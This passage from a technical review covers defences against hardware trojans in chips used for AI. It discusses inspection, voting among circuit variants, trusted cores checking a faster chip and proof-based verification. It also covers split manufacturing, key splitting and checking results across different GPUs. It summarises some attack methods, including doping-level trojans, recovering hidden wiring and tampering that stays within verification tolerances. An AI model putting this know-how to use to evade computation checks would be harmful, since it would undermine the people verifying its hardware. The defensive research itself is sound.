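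Designers can protect new chips by avoiding the nine cell types in the five matching pairs, so that every cell they use looks different from anything an attacker could put in its place. In the 28-nanometer processor, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. Improved software also found all 40 of the original trial's changes, although it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip.

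Dorschel and colleagues expect the resemblance to get worse as processes shrink, because cells become more regular. They had only one cell library for each size, so this is more a reasonable guess than a finding. The trend would matter for accelerators, which use much smaller features than any of the four chips.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, describes a contest that used a 7-nanometer process, closer to that of current accelerators. Four teams with a total of 23 designers rearranged chip layouts to leave no room for a trojan, and three attackers then tried to add one. The contest used layout files, so it tested prevention and not imaging. The designers spent about 3,240 hours and the attackers about 1,080, yet even the best layouts had weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Chips with careful layouts therefore still need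 inspection.

Knechtel and colleagues also explain why other tests of finished chips work poorly at small sizes. Some methods compare a chip's electrical behavior with that of a clean reference chip, but a buyer who distrusts the foundry has no reason to believe any of its chips are clean. Normal variation between chips can also hide the small electrical effects of a trojan.

### Changes that images miss

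The German trial examined only the lowest layers of each chip, where the cells are. An attacker who cut or rerouted a wire higher up could leave every cell looking normal. TRUST's approach of stripping and imaging all the layers would be more likely to catch this, but would take much more work.

Some trojans are hard to find because they are small. Communications of the ACM describes one by Austin and Hicks that exploits a circuit's analog behavior, meaning the voltages between those that represent 0 and 1. The attacker adds it after the design is finished, so the usual check of the design before fabrication can't reveal it. It is also too small to have much effect on the chip's power use or temperature. But it adds physical structure to the chip, so a complete set of sharp images should show it.

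Changes in doping are harder to see. A foundry adds traces of other elements to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. An attacker can alter which elements go where to leave a transistor permanently on or off without changing its shape or connections. An ordinary electron microscope image may look normal, and the netlist that software extracts from it would match the design. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, quotes the abstract of a paper that proposes such a trojan and describes it as "extremely stealthy". According to the abstract, nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

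Wilt and colleagues included doped regions among the structures that a TRUST comparison might have to recover. Special microscope techniques can show differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip this way with uniformly good quality would be expensive and difficult. They recommend such imaging only as an extra layer of inspection where the stakes justify the cost.

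## Systems designed to work with untrusted chips

Accreditation doesn't cover most commercial chips, and inspection can miss a well-hidden trojan. Some engineers therefore assume that a few bad chips will get into a system, and try to limit the harm they can do. They have tried voting among different versions of a circuit, checking an untrusted chip with a trusted one, and dividing a design or a secret so that no single factory or chip holds all of it. Each method still depends on something the designers have to trust.

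### Voting among randomized circuits

Hamlet and colleagues at Sandia applied voting among dissimilar units, a technique from reliability engineering, inside a single chip. They used software that generates variants of part of a circuit, each doing the same job with different gates.

In their model, a circuit consists of m components that must all work. Each component has a hidden flaw, which one particular pattern of k input bits triggers, and the pattern differs at random from one variant to the next. An attacker who doesn't know which variants the chip contains has to guess. If the circuit has one variant of each component, the chance that a guess makes at least one component fail is:

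q = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ

With five components and 8-bit patterns, that is 1.9%. An attacker who knew the variants could choose a working pattern and succeed every time.

Hamlet and colleagues then add votes in two ways. A "voter of compositions" has three complete copies of the circuit, each made from different variants, and votes once on their outputs. The attacker needs two copies to fail on the same input, so the formula for triple modular redundancy applies:

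p = 3q² − 2q³

A "composition of voters" has three variants of each component and votes after every component. The attacker succeeds if any of these votes goes wrong:

p = 1 − (1 − 3 × 2⁻²ᵏ + 2 × 2⁻³ᵏ)ᵐ

Voting after every component works better than voting once at the end because it corrects errors before they can combine. If one copy fails in its first component and another fails in its fourth, a single vote at the end receives two wrong outputs, while voting after each component corrects both errors.

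The table gives the attacker's chance for five components and 8-bit patterns. The overheads are averages from applying each arrangement to a set of standard test circuits on an FPGA.

| Arrangement | Attacker's chance with one guess | Extra circuit area | Change in clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1.9% | None | None |
| Voter of compositions | 0.11% | 0% | 0% |
| Composition of voters | 0.023% | 65% | −20% |

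A composition of voters has to cover every component. If one of the five has no vote, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 0.41%, which is higher than with a single vote on three complete copies.

Hamlet and colleagues explain the 0% figures by noting that the design software recognized duplicated work in the three copies of the circuit and merged it. A fault in a merged part affects every copy that uses it, so the circuits they measured probably had less protection than the formula gives. Overhead also varied widely, and the composition of voters added more than 800% to the area of one test circuit.

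An attacker can also guess more than once. If one input out of M works, trying all M will find it, and the attacker can then reuse it. Hamlet and colleagues propose switching to new variants after every attempt. The chance of at least one success in M attempts then falls only to 63%, but the chance of three or more falls to about 8%. Switching helps most when an attack has to work several times, for example once in a test and again in the real attack. Adding switching to the composition of voters brought the average extra area to 120% and the loss of speed to 30%.

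All these variants have the same logical behavior, so if the design file already contains a trojan, every variant will too, and the three copies can all give the same wrong answer. The arrangements are better suited to trojans added later, such as at the foundry. But a foundry can read fixed variants from the layout, so the choice among variants would have to be made after manufacture to stay secret. Designers also have to trust the voters and the software that produces the variants.

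Voting does nothing about leaks. If a circuit reveals data through its power consumption, three copies of it reveal the data three times over.

### Removing what the tests don't need

For trojans in design files, Hamlet and colleagues tried changing the circuit's logic as well as its gates:

1. A neural network, trained on known trojans in other circuits, flags suspicious wires in the netlist.
2. Software deletes a flagged wire or randomly changes the gates that feed it.
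3. The software simulates the altered circuit on inputs with known answers. If every answer is right, it keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it.
4. After working through all the flagged wires, it tests the finished circuit on inputs it hasn't used before.

A trojan with a rare trigger isn't used in the circuit's normal operation, so the software can usually damage it without making the circuit fail a test. The method doesn't require proof that a flagged wire belongs to a trojan.

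Hamlet and colleagues applied it to 21 versions of a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, each with a different trojan. Deleting wires disabled 17 of the trojans (81%), and so did randomizing gates. Of the four that survived randomization, two were unchanged. The other two, which were designed to drain a device's battery, changed but probably still worked.

The circuits with deleted wires passed all the final tests. The randomized ones averaged 330 wrong answers in 100,000 when the software had used 2,000 tests during randomization, and 98 when it had used 10,000. Voting among three separately randomized circuits reduced these averages to 19 and 4. The circuits tended to fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but voting still removed about 95% of the errors.

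Three circuits sometimes gave three different answers, which forces an ordinary majority voter to stop. Hamlet and colleagues designed a "healing voter" that takes a majority on each bit separately and accepts the result only if it matches one of the three answers. If the circuits output 1010, 1011 and 0010, the bit-by-bit majority is 1010, which matches the first circuit. In the trials, the healing voter stopped less often than an ordinary one but passed on slightly more wrong answers.

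The 81% result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the trojans came from the same public collection as the neural network's training examples. An attacker could design one that resembles those examples less. The method also needs tests for everything the circuit must do, because the software may break a legitimate function that the tests don't cover. It requires the netlist, which buyers of finished accelerators don't have, and the factory could still add a trojan afterward.

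### Buying the same function from several vendors

Designers can also get different versions of a circuit by buying them. Reece, Limbrick and Robinson proposed in 2011 to find malicious hardware by comparing designs from different vendors. An attacker inside one vendor can corrupt only that vendor's version, so its wrong answers should differ from the other versions' answers. Hamlet and colleagues reason that parts from independent suppliers are unlikely to show the same rare flaw at the same time.

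*SANNA*, by Poptani, Mittal and colleagues, objects that such methods assume two untrusted versions will always misbehave differently, which it calls risky in some settings. Two vendors may have licensed the same corrupted circuit block, or one attacker may have compromised both. Similarly, *Verifiable ASICs*, by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, argues that comparing chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. The paper predicted in 2016 that only four foundries in the world would be able to make chips at 14 nanometers or below.

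Versions can overlap by chance too. Hamlet and colleagues model messages that take different routes through a network, and suggest that the same mathematics could apply to chains of compilers or testers. Suppose three versions of a chip each pass through six stages of design and production, with ten possible suppliers at each stage. If the three vendors choose at random, the chance that they all use different suppliers at a given stage is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance that at least two of them share a supplier somewhere in the six stages is therefore:

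1 − 0.72⁶ = 86%

If two of the three vendors share a supplier, an attacker who knows this can corrupt that supplier and control two of the three votes. A buyer can avoid the overlap by coordinating the vendors' choices, as Airbus does with its teams. However, vendors would have to reveal their suppliers, and at some stages there may not be three suppliers to choose from.

A disagreement between two vendors' chips is strong evidence that one of them is bad, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are good, because it assumes that nobody has compromised both vendors.

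### Trusted cores that check a faster chip

If some of a system's processors are trustworthy, they can check the others. A working group of defense contractors, reporting through NDIA (2017), considered dividing a system's functions among several chips. It thought it infeasible to use only trusted chips in the most demanding designs, and recommended "wrap & monitor" for the untrusted ones. It expected the approach to have merit for many developments, with success depending on the design.

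Poptani and colleagues worked out a version of this for neural networks. They assume that a country can make trustworthy but slow processor cores, and can buy fast ones that it doesn't trust. The fast chip has no direct access to the outside world. A neural network processes data in layers, each of which uses the result of the one before, and the system handles them as follows:

1. One trusted core, the master, gives the input to the fast chip and to a second trusted core. Both start on layer 1.
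2. The fast chip finishes first. The master passes its unverified result to another trusted core, which starts on layer 2.
3. When the second trusted core finishes layer 1, the master compares its result with the fast chip's. If they match, the work on layer 2 continues.
4. If they don't match, the master throws away everything based on the wrong result, and trusted cores continue from the correct one.
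5. The system releases an output only after trusted cores have checked every layer.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose a network has three layers, each of which takes the fast chip 1 second and a trusted core 4 seconds.

| Layer | Fast chip finishes | Trusted core starts | Trusted core finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 1 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 2 s | 6 s |

The verified answer is ready after 6 seconds, compared with 12 for one trusted core working alone and 3 for the fast chip without checks. Normally a core can't start on layer 2 until layer 1 is done. The fast chip supplies a probable result for layer 1 early, so the trusted cores can work on all three layers at once.

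A trojan in the fast chip can eliminate this gain. If the chip's result for layer 1 is wrong, the master detects the error after 4 seconds, and the trusted cores need another 8 seconds to compute the remaining layers in order. The answer is still correct, but it takes 12 seconds, as it would have without the fast chip.

Poptani and colleagues tested the scheme on small ARM computer boards joined by Ethernet. A high-performance core on one board served as the untrusted chip, and low-power cores on other boards served as the trusted ones. They ran six well-known image-recognition networks with between 21 and 196 layers, at various clock speeds. The table gives the slowdown compared with running the network on the untrusted core alone.

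| Trusted cores | Mean slowdown with checking | Worst slowdown with checking | Mean slowdown with trusted hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.01% | 73.84% | 44.23% |
| 4 | 3.90% | 30.20% | 65.91% |
| 8 | 6.26% | 81.09% | 80.89% |

The means cover only the combinations of network and clock speed for which a program found the best schedule within ten hours. Those combinations differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that eight trusted cores are slower than four. (A much simpler rule, which gives the next layer to whichever trusted core is free first, produced schedules in milliseconds that were at most 0.23% slower on average.)

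The low averages partly reflect setups in which the trusted cores were not much slower than the untrusted one. The largest gap came from the VGG16 network, with the untrusted core running at 2 GHz and the trusted cores at 200 MHz. Trusted hardware alone took 9.7 times as long as the untrusted core, compared with 1.8 times as long with eight trusted cores and checking.

The fast chip shortens the wait for each answer, but the trusted cores still have to do the whole computation themselves. In the three-layer example, they use 12 seconds of computing time in total, the same as one core would need on its own. If a system has many separate inputs, the trusted cores could take one each and finish just as many per hour without the fast chip.

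An AI developer who checked a whole training run this way would therefore need as much trusted computing capacity as the run uses, and could train on that hardware directly. Checking only a sample of the work would require less. Poptani and colleagues tested only finished networks, not training.

The scheme avoids the weakness of buying from several vendors because it makes no assumption about how the untrusted chip misbehaves. Its users still have to trust the master, the other trusted cores and the software on them. They also have to isolate the fast chip, because the checks stop it from leaking secrets through the system's normal connections but not through a hidden radio signal or its power consumption. The scheme also requires the two kinds of core to produce matching results. Both kinds in the test used the same ARM instruction set, which makes matching easier than it would be between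 accelerators that round numbers differently.

### Proofs that are cheaper to check than to repeat

Wahby and colleagues designed a system called Zebra to check an untrusted chip's results without repeating the computation. The untrusted chip (the "prover") computes a result and a proof that the result is correct. A trusted chip from an older factory (the "verifier") then checks the proof.

Designers first write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The chips then go through these steps:

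1. The prover computes the output and sends it to the verifier.
2. The verifier asks randomly chosen questions about the output layer. The prover's answers reduce the claim that this layer is correct to a claim about the layer before it.
3. The two repeat this for each layer, working back toward the inputs.
4. The last claim concerns only the inputs, which the verifier already has, so it can check that claim itself.

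If the output is wrong, the prover has to give false answers that stay consistent through every layer, without knowing what the verifier will ask next. For a computation with d layers of G operations and an output of |y| numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance that it gets away with this is less than:

(log₂|y| + 5d log₂G) / p

The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result is below one in a quadrillion for a computation with 20 layers, 16,384 operations and outputs per layer, and arithmetic modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. This bound holds regardless of the prover's computing power or strategy.

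Doing this computation directly takes 327,680 operations. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of layers times the logarithm of their width, plus the number of inputs and outputs. So for wide computations, the verifier's work grows much more slowly than the work of doing the computation.

In earlier systems of this kind, proving a result took at least 100,000 times as much work as computing it, and usually more than 10 million times. Wahby and colleagues hoped to offset this with the difference in efficiency between chips from old and new factories. By their figures, one multiplication used about 1,000 times as much energy on a 350-nanometer chip as on a 45-nanometer one.

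Zebra's performance estimates came from circuit designs and simulations, with a 350-nanometer verifier and a 7-nanometer prover. The baseline was a trusted 350-nanometer chip that does the whole computation itself. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, Zebra was about as good as the baseline for 1,024 points and two to three times better for larger transforms. It was about twice as good at running several hundred elliptic-curve operations in parallel. The verifier, which used the older chip technology, consumed most of the energy. For an 8,192-point transform, its calculations used about 17,000 microjoules and the prover's used 150.

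Zebra breaks even with the trusted chip only if the trusted factory is more than a decade behind, the computation has tens of thousands of operations, and the computation suits arithmetic modulo a prime. Comparisons and ordinary fixed-width integers make the proof much larger. Neural networks fit poorly because training uses rounded fractional numbers and many networks rely on comparisons between values. Even when Zebra breaks even, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the modern chip without a proof. Wahby and colleagues note that a buyer who trusts a modern processor is probably best off running the computation on that.

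Zebra's users have to trust the verifier chip and whoever connects it to the prover. The prover must not be able to influence the verifier, which might require separate power supplies and shielding. The verifier also needs data that someone trustworthy has prepared in advance, which the operator periodically receives on a hard drive. The proof guarantees only that the answer is correct. A prover can still withhold an answer, so the verifier may need a way to shut the system down safely.

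### Splitting a chip between two factories

Split manufacturing tries to keep an untrusted factory from learning enough about a chip to plant a useful trojan. According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA later adopted it, and the page for the resulting program, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, lists both universities and Northrop Grumman among the contractors.

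A chip factory makes the transistors first, then adds layers of metal wires above them, with the finest at the bottom. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted factory, which can be less advanced, adds the upper wires. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011), slides for companies interested in the program, gives the offshore foundry 15 to 25 of the masks and a secure US facility one to eight. The foundry can see every gate but not how all of them connect, so it has trouble telling which gates matter.

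Test chips made this way had almost no faults, and the method reduced their performance by about 5%. But the two factories' processes must be compatible, because the trusted factory's vertical connections have to land on the untrusted foundry's wires with some margin on each side. If the smallest connection is 100 nanometers wide and needs a margin of 20 nanometers on each side, the wires at the split must be at least 140 nanometers wide. Modern processes have more complicated rules, and Perez and Pagliarini note that it is hard to find two compatible foundries willing to work together.

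Splitting a chip at a lower metal layer hides more connections. In one large test circuit, splitting at the eighth metal layer left 1.2% as many unconnected wire ends as splitting at the second. But memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so designers who split the chip below those layers have to redesign the blocks.

The foundry can try to guess the missing wires. Design software puts connected gates close together to save space and time, so a simple attack joins each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. A more advanced "network-flow" attack considers all the connections together. It also uses other clues, such as the direction in which a cut wire was heading and how many gates one output can drive. Perez and Pagliarini collected results for circuits of very different sizes:

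| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest partner, circuit laid out in separate blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest partner, circuit laid out as a whole | 3,513 | 42% |
| Nearest partner, circuit laid out as a whole | 94,249 | Under 1% |
| Network flow | 3,513 | 93% |
| Network flow | 94,249 | 17% |
| Nearby cells | 847,000 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning | 847,000 | 2.6% |

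These results suggest that size protects a chip, and an accelerator is far larger than any of these circuits. But an attacker may not need to know every connection to plant one trojan. In the largest circuit, machine learning produced a short list that contained the right partner in up to 83% of cases. Other researchers treated each possible connection as a switch and used a logic solver to find the settings, rebuilding circuits of up to 94,249 gates that behaved exactly like the originals.

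Designers can respond by moving connected gates apart or moving more wires into the hidden layers. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) reports that the network-flow attack defeated most of the protections proposed by then. Perez and Pagliarini consider the security of the basic method still under debate, partly because researchers test it on very different circuits and give the attacker different information.

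Split manufacturing requires trust in the design team as well as the second factory. If someone leaks the netlist to the foundry, hiding the upper wires achieves nothing. The method also doesn't stop a foundry that only wants the chips to fail early, because the foundry can weaken transistors at random without knowing what they do. Only the company that commissions a chip can choose to split its manufacturing, so an AI developer that buys finished accelerators can't use this protection on its own.

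### Splitting a key among many chips

Voting protects the correctness of an answer but makes secrets less safe, because every extra copy of a secret gives a trojan another chance to leak it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that instead gives each chip only a share of the secret. The paper compares this design with the 777's flight computer and points out that repeating a computation alone doesn't protect confidential data.

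Their device, called Myst, stores cryptographic keys and uses them to decrypt messages and sign documents. It has 120 smart-card chips, which work in groups. A group creates a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random number as its secret share and calculates a matching public value.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value, a kind of fingerprint that commits the chip to the value without revealing it.
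3. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their public values and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the public values together to get the group's public key. The private key is the sum of the secret shares, but no chip ever calculates it.

The hashes prevent a corrupted chip from waiting for the others' public values and then choosing its own so that the total matches a private key it already knows.

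As a toy example, suppose the key is a number from 0 to 99 and three chips hold the shares 17, 58 and 61. The shares add up to 136, and the last two digits are the key, 36. An attacker who knows the first two shares still can't rule out any of the 100 possible keys. When the device decrypts or signs, each chip does part of the calculation using its own share, and the device combines the results.

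The key therefore stays secret if even one chip in the group is honest. If each chip has an independent probability p of being bad, the probability that a group of k chips is secure is:

1 − pᵏ

If each chip independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of three chips is good is 99.9%, and one good chip is enough to keep the key secret. The key also stays secret if every chip is compromised, as long as different attackers control the chips and don't cooperate.

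This protection makes the device easier to stop, because a single chip that does not take part can block its whole group. Designers can relax the rule so that using the key does not require every chip. The table compares the options when each chip has a 10% chance of being under one attacker's control.

| Arrangement | Attacker learns the key | Attacker can stop the device |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
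| Three chips that each hold the whole key and vote | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Key split among three chips, all needed | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Key split among three chips, any two enough | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Mavroudis and colleagues designed Myst to require every chip in a group, because they considered a shutdown easier to notice and repair than a leak. Several groups can use the same key, so Myst keeps running if one chip wears out. But every group has the same mix of manufacturers, so a trojan in one maker's chips could shut down all the groups at once.

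The extra chips add little delay. Decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 0.8% to that time. Signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of group size. Creating a key was slower, with each extra chip adding about 90 milliseconds. With its chips divided into 40 groups of three, the device could do 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

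Myst's users don't have to trust the controller that passes messages between the chips, because the chips sign their messages and encrypt the secret ones. They do have to trust the operator who chooses the chips and sets up the groups, and the software that runs on every chip. A mistake in that software would be a common-mode fault. An attacker who takes over an authorized computer can also use Myst to sign or decrypt data, but not to get the key.

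An AI developer could use a device like this to guard the keys that encrypt a model's weights (the numbers the model has learned). But accelerators that compute on unencrypted data need the decrypted weights to run or train the model, so a trojan in an accelerator could still read them.

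## Comparing results from different AI accelerators

Voting, trusted cores and most other checks on untrusted chips compare one chip's answer with another's. This is difficult with AI accelerators because different accelerator models often give slightly different answers to the same calculation, even when none has a fault or a trojan. Engineers can allow for these differences, force the chips to match exactly or compare many outputs statistically. Attackers can also exploit the differences.

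### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer has to round the result of each addition. As a result, the order of the additions can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show this by adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, a 16-bit format:

| Order | First result | Final result |
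|---|---|---|
| (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) | −65,503, which rounds to −65,504 | 0 |

FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart, so in the second case the 1 disappears.

AI models spend most of their computing time adding up long lists of products, and accelerators don't all add them in the same order. Badash and colleagues gave two Nvidia GPUs a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added 10,000 small numbers that should total 1 and got 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

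### Kernels, number formats and matrix units

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. It divides each long sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and then combines the partial sums. The fastest way to divide the work depends on the GPU and on the size of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The resulting settings were the same on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine.

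The same GPU can therefore give different results for the same input. Some kernels add partial sums in whatever order they finish. Others divide the work differently depending on how many requests the GPU is handling at once, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. The 32-bit format FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 have 11 and 8. A program that specifies FP32 may still run at lower precision, because Nvidia GPUs usually round the inputs of FP32 multiplications to 11 binary digits unless the programmer turns this off.

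Most of the arithmetic takes place in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia doesn't fully document how these units add up the products, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers. In FP16, GPUs of the A100's generation add 16 products in two stages and keep 24 binary digits during the addition. Those of the H100's generation add all 16 in one stage and keep 25 digits. GPUs from the two generations can therefore give different results even when they run the same kernel on the same inputs.

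### How far healthy chips drift apart

Cooper and colleagues measured the effect on text from three small language models, using four sets of test questions. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so with exact arithmetic every run would have produced the same text. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, 6% to 25% of answers repeated on the same GPU differed. Across the three types of GPU, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least one pair.

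These differences come from near-ties between the two most probable tokens. At about 1% of positions, the best token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. A typical difference between two GPUs in BF16 changed the ratio of their probabilities by about 6.5%, which is sometimes enough to change which token is chosen. After one token changes, the rest of the answer can differ too.

In training, small differences build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three training runs with the same random seed on the same model of GPU. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed, by about 2.5 parts in a million. After a full run, the weights of two language models trained this way had a cosine similarity of 0.110, where 1 means they point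 in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. For two models trained from different seeds, the similarity was 0.0004.

In the reinforcement learning experiments of *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), switching from Nvidia's H200 to its B200 could change the model's text from the first training step. Splitting each batch of examples into pieces of a different size could also change the course of training. But when the hardware and settings stayed the same, all five repeat runs matched bit for bit.

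Comparing two finished models can't show whether a chip tampered with one of them, because two runs without tampering can also produce very different models. A useful check has to give both chips the same weights and data and compare their results after a single training step or operation.

### Setting a tolerance

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a scheme in which a protected processor checks training on an untrusted GPU. The scheme needs a tolerance because an exact comparison of even a single step would reject every correct run.

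Rounding theory gives a safe upper limit on the normal difference. Each addition can introduce a relative error of up to u, which is about 6 in 100 million for FP32. If no number passes through more than d additions on its way to the total, then:

error ≤ d × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes, ignoring signs)

Adding 4,096 numbers one after another gives a d of about 4,096. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives a d of 12, so the limit is about 340 times smaller. *DTX* (2026) uses this formula in testing a new accelerator. The tests require exact matches from individual circuits and allow a tolerance only where the chip can reorder a sum. All 78,292 values checked against this tolerance in the training tests were within the limit.

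Such limits cover the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared worst-case limits with limits based on measured differences among four Nvidia GPUs. For language models and similar networks, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. They then tested attacks in which someone who knows the limits tries to change a model's final answer without exceeding them at any operation. With the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B. With the measured limits, none succeeded, even when the limits were made three times looser, and there were no false alarms.

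This is strong evidence that tolerances can work for finished models in FP32. But training often uses lower precision, which makes normal differences larger. According to *TTrace* (2025), which compares training runs to find software bugs, the differences also vary between parts of a model, so no single threshold works for all of them.

Errors within a tolerance can also build up during training, as they can in navigation. If a check accepts an error of one part in a million in the weights at each step, random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.03% over 100,000 steps, but errors chosen by an attacker could reach 10%. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* limits this by checking randomly chosen steps, without revealing which, and subtracting every difference it tolerates from a fixed budget. An attacker can still use up the budget, but can't keep adding errors indefinitely.

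### Forcing chips to match

The other approach is to remove the differences, most simply by fixing the order of every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. A matrix multiplication produces many separate sums, so the GPU can compute different sums in parallel as long as it adds the terms within each one in a set order.

Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters in FP32 took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software on an A100, and 374% longer on the older T4. RepOps supports only FP32, because GPUs follow a common arithmetic standard more consistently in that format than in shorter ones. It therefore can't use low-precision matrix units, which Badash and colleagues say are ten or more times faster for some calculations. Compared with normal low-precision training, the slowdown would probably be much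 larger than 67%. RepOps also worked on only one GPU at a time.

Cooper and colleagues used a similar method, ReproFuse, to run trained models. It stores weights in BF16 but does the main matrix multiplications in FP32 without the matrix units. These multiplications matched bit for bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The complete models also produced identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one token differed because ReproFuse didn't control the attention calculation, which relates words to one another. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in FP32 but doesn't guarantee a match.

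Making results match exactly slows computation much less when all the chips are the same model. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for kernels that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in 2025. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changed a widely used compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced pattern. Of the 27 kernels they timed, 19 ran within 10% of their normal speed or faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its whole training process repeatable, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the slowdown as minimal. Large training runs can therefore use exact comparison between identical chips, but those chips would share any trojan in their design.

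In a controlled rounding method that Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published in 2024, the trainer calculates in higher precision and then rounds to the intended format, which removes most small differences. If a value falls close to the point between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it rounded so that the checker can do the same. Arun and colleagues report that training the language model GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and that a version with 1.5 billion parameters generated 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. The method fails if a difference is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

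Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers give the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. One technique, the Ozaki scheme, splits each fractional number into small integers that a GPU can multiply and add exactly. According to Yang and colleagues, the scheme takes several times as much computation as ordinary multiplication.

| Method | Measured cost | Where results match |
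|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Training takes 67% longer on an A100, 374% longer on a T4 | Different Nvidia GPUs, in FP32 |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast | Three Nvidia generations, main multiplications only |
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | About 20% slower matrix multiplication | GPUs of the same type |
| Controlled rounding | Training takes 20% to 40% longer | Different GPUs, if the extra digits absorb every difference |
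| Ozaki scheme | Several times the work | In principle, any chip with exact integer arithmetic |

None of these researchers has shown a complete model giving bit-for-bit identical results on accelerators from two companies. Cooper and colleagues call this an open problem, since the companies' software differs as well as their chips. Arun and colleagues came closest, getting identical results from some Llama models on a CPU and a GPU. Yang and colleagues built one tool for Nvidia's instructions and another for AMD's. Each can prove that two compiled kernels give identical results, but neither compares an Nvidia kernel with an AMD one.

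Fixing the order of operations also removes some of the dissimilarity that makes a second chip useful, because both chips have to follow the same sequence, usually from the same source code, as the 777's flight computers do.

### Imitating one chip on another

Badash and colleagues let the GPU run its normal kernels and check the results on an ordinary CPU. Their software, Hawkeye, reproduces the rounding and order of addition of Nvidia's matrix units. It matched the GPU exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks and also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

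Hawkeye suits dissimilar redundancy well because the checker can be a completely different processor and its results can still be required to match the GPU's exactly. If a trojan changed a result on a rare input, Hawkeye would calculate what the GPU normally gives, and the two answers would differ. But if a trojan was already active when the researchers tested the GPU, Hawkeye could reproduce its effects and fail to detect it.

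Hawkeye doesn't slow the GPU down, but the CPU takes much longer than the GPU to do the same multiplication. Hawkeye also covers only matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia hardware. Badash and colleagues have not yet used it to check a complete model, which would require imitating other operations such as attention.

### Comparing outputs statistically

When exact matching isn't possible, a checker can look at many outputs and ask whether they differ more than usual. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a test for language models:

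1. The provider runs the model and returns its text. A language model normally picks tokens partly at random, so both sides agree on the random numbers in advance.
2. The checker feeds the same text through its own copy of the model.
3. At each position, the checker calculates a score for every possible token, including the agreed random number, and finds the token it would have picked.
4. It subtracts the score of the provider's token from the score of its own. The result is zero if they picked the same one.
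5. It averages these differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is unusually high.

Suppose the checker's highest-scoring token has a score of 8.30. If the provider picked a token that the checker scores at 8.28, the difference of 0.02 is probably due to rounding. If the provider's token scores 3.10, the difference of 5.20 suggests that something else is wrong.

In normal operation, the two sides picked the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens, the test could distinguish the correct model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers. Given a random sample from each, it would score the compressed model's sample higher more than 99.9% of the time. A second version of the test, which compared some of the model's internal values, achieved the same accuracy with two tokens.

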